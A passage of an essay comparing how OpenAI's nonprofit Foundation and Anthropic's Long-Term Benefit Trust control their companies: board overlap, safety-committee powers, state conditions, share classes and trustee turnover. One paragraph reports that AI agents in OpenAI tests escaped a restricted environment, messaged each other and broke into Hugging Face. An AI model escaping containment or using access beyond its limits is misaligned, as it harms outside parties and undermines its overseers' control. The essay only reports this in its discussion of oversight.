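| Changing the company's mission, selling material assets or creating most kinds of new voting shares | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |
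| Halting the release of an AI model on safety grounds | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Giving up the Class N stock | The Foundation |

The investors' power to remove directors is weaker than it looks. If votes followed the October 2025 shareholdings, Microsoft had about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation, so the other investors could not reach the two-thirds needed for removal without it. Even if investors removed three directors from a board of nine, the Foundation could appoint three replacements with the same views.

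The company needs the Foundation's approval to issue more Class N stock or to weaken the rights attached to it, so it cannot easily dilute the Foundation's power. The Missouri Baptists lost the Windermere conference centre because they had no similar clause. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still appoint the board. But the Foundation's directors can choose to surrender the Class N stock, so the arrangement depends on who those directors are.

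### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together.

Both states required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both the Foundation's board and the company's. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. California's wording asks for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on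 the board in 2025 had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version does not include the word "current", and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also direct the company. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to dismiss one of the company's directors, they would need the votes of four of those nine, who would be voting on a colleague's removal or possibly their own. This arrangement is close to the mirror board at Trinity Health. The conditions require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties. Training can remind directors which board they are acting for, but they will still know what they decided on the other board and why.

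Some directors also have business interests of their own. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Taylor, the chair, runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner, and Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. This doesn't prove that any director put his own money first, but it does mean that very few people on either board could lose OpenAI's goodwill without harming their own interests.

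### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power over the company's daily work. California's conditions give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a release. On these matters the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the information its directors receive.

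Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is still the best evidence that the nonprofit can slow the company down, although outsiders cannot tell whether either requested delay did the company much harm.

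A harder test came after the trial, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI employees had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but not what the committee knew beforehand. It may never have heard about these warnings, or it may have heard and agreed to let the tests continue.

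Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although the conditions oblige the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Without staff, a committee of part-time directors depends on the company's employees to tell it what they might have done wrong. In 2024 the members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve now that Christiano has joined, three of the five members also sit on the company's board. The conditions require only the chair to stay off that board.

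In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could very soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A board that only wanted agreement would probably not have chosen someone so blunt. But the other directors chose him during a public outcry over the Hugging Face attack, and they can remove him.

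### How far the state acts as protector

California's attorney general has a weaker right than a protector's veto. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, a loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. If he objects, he has to persuade a court, which makes him more like the enforcer of a purpose trust than a protector. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The agreement that sets these terms continues until both sides consent in writing to end it.

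He also receives more information than most charity regulators. Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. In principle, both attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission.

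But neither state has a say in who joins the Foundation's own board. California's conditions do not require advance notice of board elections, which Pennsylvania obtained from the Hershey trustees. Delaware must receive notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a phrase that probably does not cover an ordinary appointment. If the Hershey notice rule had applied to OpenAI in July 2026, officials could have asked about Vélez's and Vince's business with the company before the vote.

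The mission is also hard for a court to apply. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to benefit humanity, and almost any product could fit that description. OpenAI's published charter is more specific. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company had to adopt the charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that this commitment is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company.

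California also has an interest in OpenAI's growth, which may make it slow to demand a long halt to the company's main product. The memorandum mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy, and the memorandum's first condition keeps both headquarters in California. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the promise to stay among the concessions Attorney General Rob Bonta won.

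However, Bonta's office confirmed in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, and in September it announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Without the two attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company in 2025.

### Secure, illusory or too free?

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, argued that the conditions ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On paper she has a good case, because the Foundation appoints the whole board, the company shares the Foundation's mission, and profit cannot lawfully influence a safety decision.

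Critics doubt that the directors will use these powers against a company they also run. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. He overlooked November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to do so and failed. Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit at least since then.

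Not For Private Gain is less dismissive, calling the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but worse than the structure it replaced. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and was supposed to govern the most advanced AI itself. Now the mission has priority only on safety and security, which leaves out lobbying, for example. The contract setting out the committee's approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what "safety and security" covers.

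Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that the directors are still free to ruin investors. The directors must ignore profit on safety questions, and Delaware law lets them give it as little weight as they like on everything else. A court will uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Fried and Reiter don't expect another crisis soon, because the new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently and unhappy engineers could again leave for a competitor. They worry instead about the directors who will come later, since nobody yet knows who they will be.

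Both sides accept that nobody outside the Foundation can vote out its directors. They disagree about whether the directors will neglect the mission or the investors, and so far the critics have more evidence. Since 2023 the board has proposed giving up control, kept the two boards almost identical and apparently left its safety committee without staff. The main evidence against the critics is Kolter's two delays, which seem to have caused no serious conflict with investors.

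Money may push the directors in the same direction. The Foundation holds $167 billion, making it the largest US charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost the Foundation about $8 billion on paper. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Its directors could sincerely believe that a faster release served humanity by paying for more medical research.

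### Preparing to sell shares to the public

OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing by July 2026. In September, Altman said the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

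A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint the board. Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI explain this right and its risks to investors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive.

A listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue. While the company is private, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of its stock can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the other interests. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is $25 billion of stock. Once a public benefit corporation is listed on a national exchange, Delaware law lowers the threshold to $2 million of stock if that is less than 2%. These lawsuits would be hard to win, particularly over safety, but directors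 might still prefer to avoid them.

Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowers the price investors will pay, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The Foundation's board would have to decide whether to ask, and nine of its eleven members would also be directors of the company that would benefit.

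## Anthropic: a self-selecting trust that appoints most of the board

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives these two roles to different people. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed most of Anthropic's directors. Its few trustees do not sit on the company's board, are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and choose their own successors.

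### Two layers

The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, like the one that funded Facebook's Oversight Board. It shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It owns a single Class T share, which earns no profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The board can dismiss the chief executive.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under Anthropic's share listing documents, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they think a new model is dangerous, they cannot order the company to withhold it, but they can advise against its release and then replace the directors who allowed it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

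Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews. Since then the trustees have filled vacancies themselves, "in a manner akin to the directors of a hospital", according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Morley, a Yale law professor, and his co-authors advised Anthropic on the design. They write that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to the final prospectus for the listing, the trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, with advance notice to the board's nominating committee.

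KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on it, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board. The company's leaders can therefore argue against a candidate before the trustees vote. Neither rule gives them a veto, but trustees who rely on the company for information may hesitate to choose someone its president strongly dislikes.

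Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because the other trustees must reconsider each member every year. The short terms also make dissent risky, as they do at the Hershey Trust. Three trustees who agree can drop the other two within a year and choose both replacements.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter: handing over a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring most of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to lobby the directors or replace them. This right is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's reserved powers because the company does not need the trustees' consent.

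Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Those exceptions are sensible, but the company decides first whether they apply, and trustees cannot easily challenge a refusal if they don't know what the documents contain.

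### A majority that took years to appoint

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. Lawyers used the delay to look for weaknesses, and the committee became the trust. The trust could at first choose one of the five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes, and that young companies often work best when few people govern them.

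The trust filled its seats slowly. Its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Under the 2023 charter, the trust would gain the right to choose a majority of the board on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board made that determination promptly, the trust could have chosen a third director by July 2025.

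The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That gave the trust four of the seven seats, including one held by Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Looking back at the 2023 promise, the business ethicist Kingston answered "Kinda" to whether the trust really elects a majority. Anthropic met its own deadline more than a year early, but the trust had probably gone at least nine months without using a power it already had.

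The trust's appointees held a majority on the board for about a month, until Kreps resigned in May and left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. loops notes that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that split the two groups. The trust had not named a replacement by 7 October, although it has very little to do besides appointing directors. There is no sign that the directors did split this way, but an outside appointer that leaves a seat empty for more than four months gives up much of the protection the seat was meant to provide.

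### Who the trustees have been

Only one of the first five trustees was still serving three years later.

| Trustee | Background on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures' American charity | 2023 | Early 2026 |
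| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment and a former judge | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | June 2026 | Still serving |
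| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. Earlier, after Christiano left, three people held all the trust's powers for more than a year, and any two of them could have chosen a new trustee.

After a close reading of Anthropic's listing papers, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his conclusion. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was the only trustee known for technical research on controlling AI, and nobody with that background has replaced him. Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke all came from public policy or large institutions.

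The change is smaller than it appears, because the trust never had more than one such researcher, and two of the original five trustees ran global health organisations. Stubbs also understands technical evidence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on national security.

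Anthropic has not described any of this as a change of direction. It said Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano to take a post at the government's AI Safety Institute. When Fontaine joined, Dario Amodei said that advanced AI increasingly overlapped with national security. In both 2023 and 2026, the company named the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic published a farewell statement from Robinson, who said the leadership's commitment to safety had endured as the company grew.

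Each of these reasons is plausible on its own. A former central banker knows how an institution keeps its independence from people who want quick results, and that knowledge may matter more to a trust than skill at testing models. But a safety dispute would probably depend on technical evidence produced by the company's own staff. If none of the trustees were a specialist, they would have to hire one or trust the staff, and the model might already be in use before they formed a view.

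### Five kinds of share

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and they closed the next day at $88.91. A new charter divided the votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
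| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors the trust does not choose, so under the new arrangement the founders can fill those seats on their own. Investors used to have their own director, in a seat Anthropic created in 2023 so that the board would always hear their views. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

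Selling more shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The founders' share expires once their company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust "generally" has authority over its four seats. Zinner notes that one seat, apparently one of those four, requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the sitting board, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, less than a majority.

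### Who can override the trust

Reports before the listing often said that changing or ending the trust without its consent required 85% of votes. That figure comes from an older charter and leaves out part of the rule. Longterm Wiki's automated check of that charter found two ways to do this in the period beginning a year after the trust gained its right to appoint a majority of the board. One required 85% of all voting power, and the other involved a 75% vote of stock held by the founders.

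The rule then became harder to find. In the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing changed who has votes, so the old percentages may no longer apply. Mowshowitz reads the new papers as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock for employees that has no value and votes only on a few matters. The company refers investors to the prospectus's sections on its governance structure and capital stock for the details, including the majorities required.

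If the old 85% test still applied to general votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and would need the other 34.9% from Class A shares, or about 70% of that class. Each founder owns about 240 million of those shares. Public investors could not reach even a majority without the founders. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, but their Class N shares would not count.

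Either way, it seems nobody can remove the trust if the founders object. It is as if Edith Lowe had let her niece choose most of the Harbour Street Music School's directors, but the head of the school and the teachers could take that power away if they acted together.

The charter and the prospectus are public, but on 7 October the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were not. The voting agreement may matter a great deal because, as loops points out, it could require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. loops thought both agreements might be published with the listing papers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits filed with those papers, but that does not guarantee that either agreement is among them.

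### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff conclude in 2027 that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough, and the board votes to release the model. The trustees want directors who would delay the release.

The trustees first have to find out about the staff's warning. Their right to advance notice covers major changes, such as handing a model to someone else, but may not cover an ordinary product release. Unless a director or an employee tells them, they might learn about the warning from the news. They can then demand the test results, but the company can delay them by arguing about what is confidential.

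Next, the trustees have to agree. If they decide by majority, as they do when choosing new trustees, three of the four now in office must vote to replace the directors, so two doubtful trustees could prevent it. The trustees would also face pressure from people they have worked with for years, and the trust agreement requires them to consult the company on certain key matters.

The trustees can, with three votes, use the Class T share to remove the directors it elected. Public shareholders, Amazon and Google have no vote on this, nor do the founders with their 50.1%. But the trustees need to have replacements ready. If they dismissed four directors on Monday and elected new ones on Friday, the three directors chosen by the founders would be the whole board until then. If someone also withheld approval for the seat that requires it, the new board would be tied at three votes each, and the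 chief executive would break the tie, provided his casting vote had survived the listing.

Morley and colleagues explain that the company can try to stop the trustees by suing to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Either could argue that the trustees had ignored investors, since the trust's purpose requires them to balance profit against the public interest. The company would have to sue quickly, because once the new directors took office they would control its lawyers.

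The new directors could postpone the release the same day, and they could also dismiss the chief executive. But they would owe their duties to the company, and after seeing the evidence they might decide he had been right. The trustees cannot tell the directors how to vote, though they can replace them again.

The founders' best remaining option would be to override the trust. At least four of the seven would have to agree; otherwise their votes would follow the public's, and investors who had just watched the share price fall would probably side with the chief executive. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would also need the employees' votes. Anthropic's employees might side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, particularly if much of their wealth was in the company's shares. But they might instead support the trust, because many of them joined for the company's reputation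 for safety and, in this case, their own colleagues would have raised the alarm.

Even without votes, Anthropic's suppliers could make a long delay expensive. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments come due in the year after September 2026. But the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could pay those bills during a delay of several months.

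So the trustees could probably delay this release if they acted together and had good replacements waiting. They would be much less likely to still have their power a year later, unless some of the founders or a good share of the employees agreed with them.

### The case for a fail-safe

In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. The company wanted a way to fix mistakes in the design, since few people get such a design right the first time. Trustees and shareholders can make most changes by agreement, as trustees and directors could until the trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board. The supermajority vote, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", is for cases where the trustees refuse. Morley and colleagues explain that the required majority was designed to rise as people learned how the trust worked and the technology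 became more powerful.

The fail-safe lets outsiders correct the trustees, which most self-selecting boards don't allow. If three trustees came under the influence of a competitor or a foreign government, they could replace their two colleagues and then most of Anthropic's directors within a year, without breaking a rule. A court might eventually intervene, but the competitor could have the company's most powerful model by then.

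Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of its dismissal clause, although they do not claim that Anthropic has removed the conflict between mission and profit. They argue that because investors can end the trust, trustees will avoid a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's and investors will pay more for the shares.

That argument was stronger before the listing. It depends on investors having the power to end the trust, but the founders now have more than half of the general votes and one of them is the chief executive. Investors who thought the trustees were destroying the company could not act without the founders' help, while the founders would need only the employees' support, even if they disliked the trustees for reasons that had nothing to do with investors' money. The clause now mainly protects the managers whom the trust's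 directors are supposed to supervise. Dario Amodei's allies might be able to end the trust by a vote, without having to threaten to leave as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI.

### Weak, opaque, or waiting for its turn?

For years before the listing, critics argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. The trust is not known to have removed a director or forced a change in the company's plans. That is weak evidence that it has no influence, because the same would be true if its directors had quietly persuaded management to be careful. The trustees' slowness in appointing directors is better evidence, because the appointments were entirely within their control.

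The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque. loops argues that a company whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who governs its models and how, and wants it to publish both agreements. Anthropic could do this without revealing anything about its technology. Secrecy also weakens the trust, since employees and journalists cannot object to a breach of rules they have never read. The listing will help in one respect, because American listed companies must report a director's departure within days.

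*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who can say no when safety and commercial pressure conflict. For now the founders matter most, because they manage the company, choose three directors and can apparently overrule the trust if employees agree. The trust is a useful check if one or two founders change their views, but a much weaker one if all seven do. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the share listing to put more pressure on this arrangement.

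The trust could become much more powerful when the founders leave. Once their special share expires, Class A shareholders will control the general vote, and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. The trust will still choose four of the seven directors. Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who doesn't support the mission. In that case, according to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but those provisions leave them wide discretion.

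Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Its trustees may be people none of the original five ever met, each chosen for a one-year term by a majority of a very small group. Anthropic could prepare by giving trustees longer, staggered terms and requiring four of the five to approve a new trustee. It could also let a named outside body fill any seat on the trust or the board that stays empty for ninety days.
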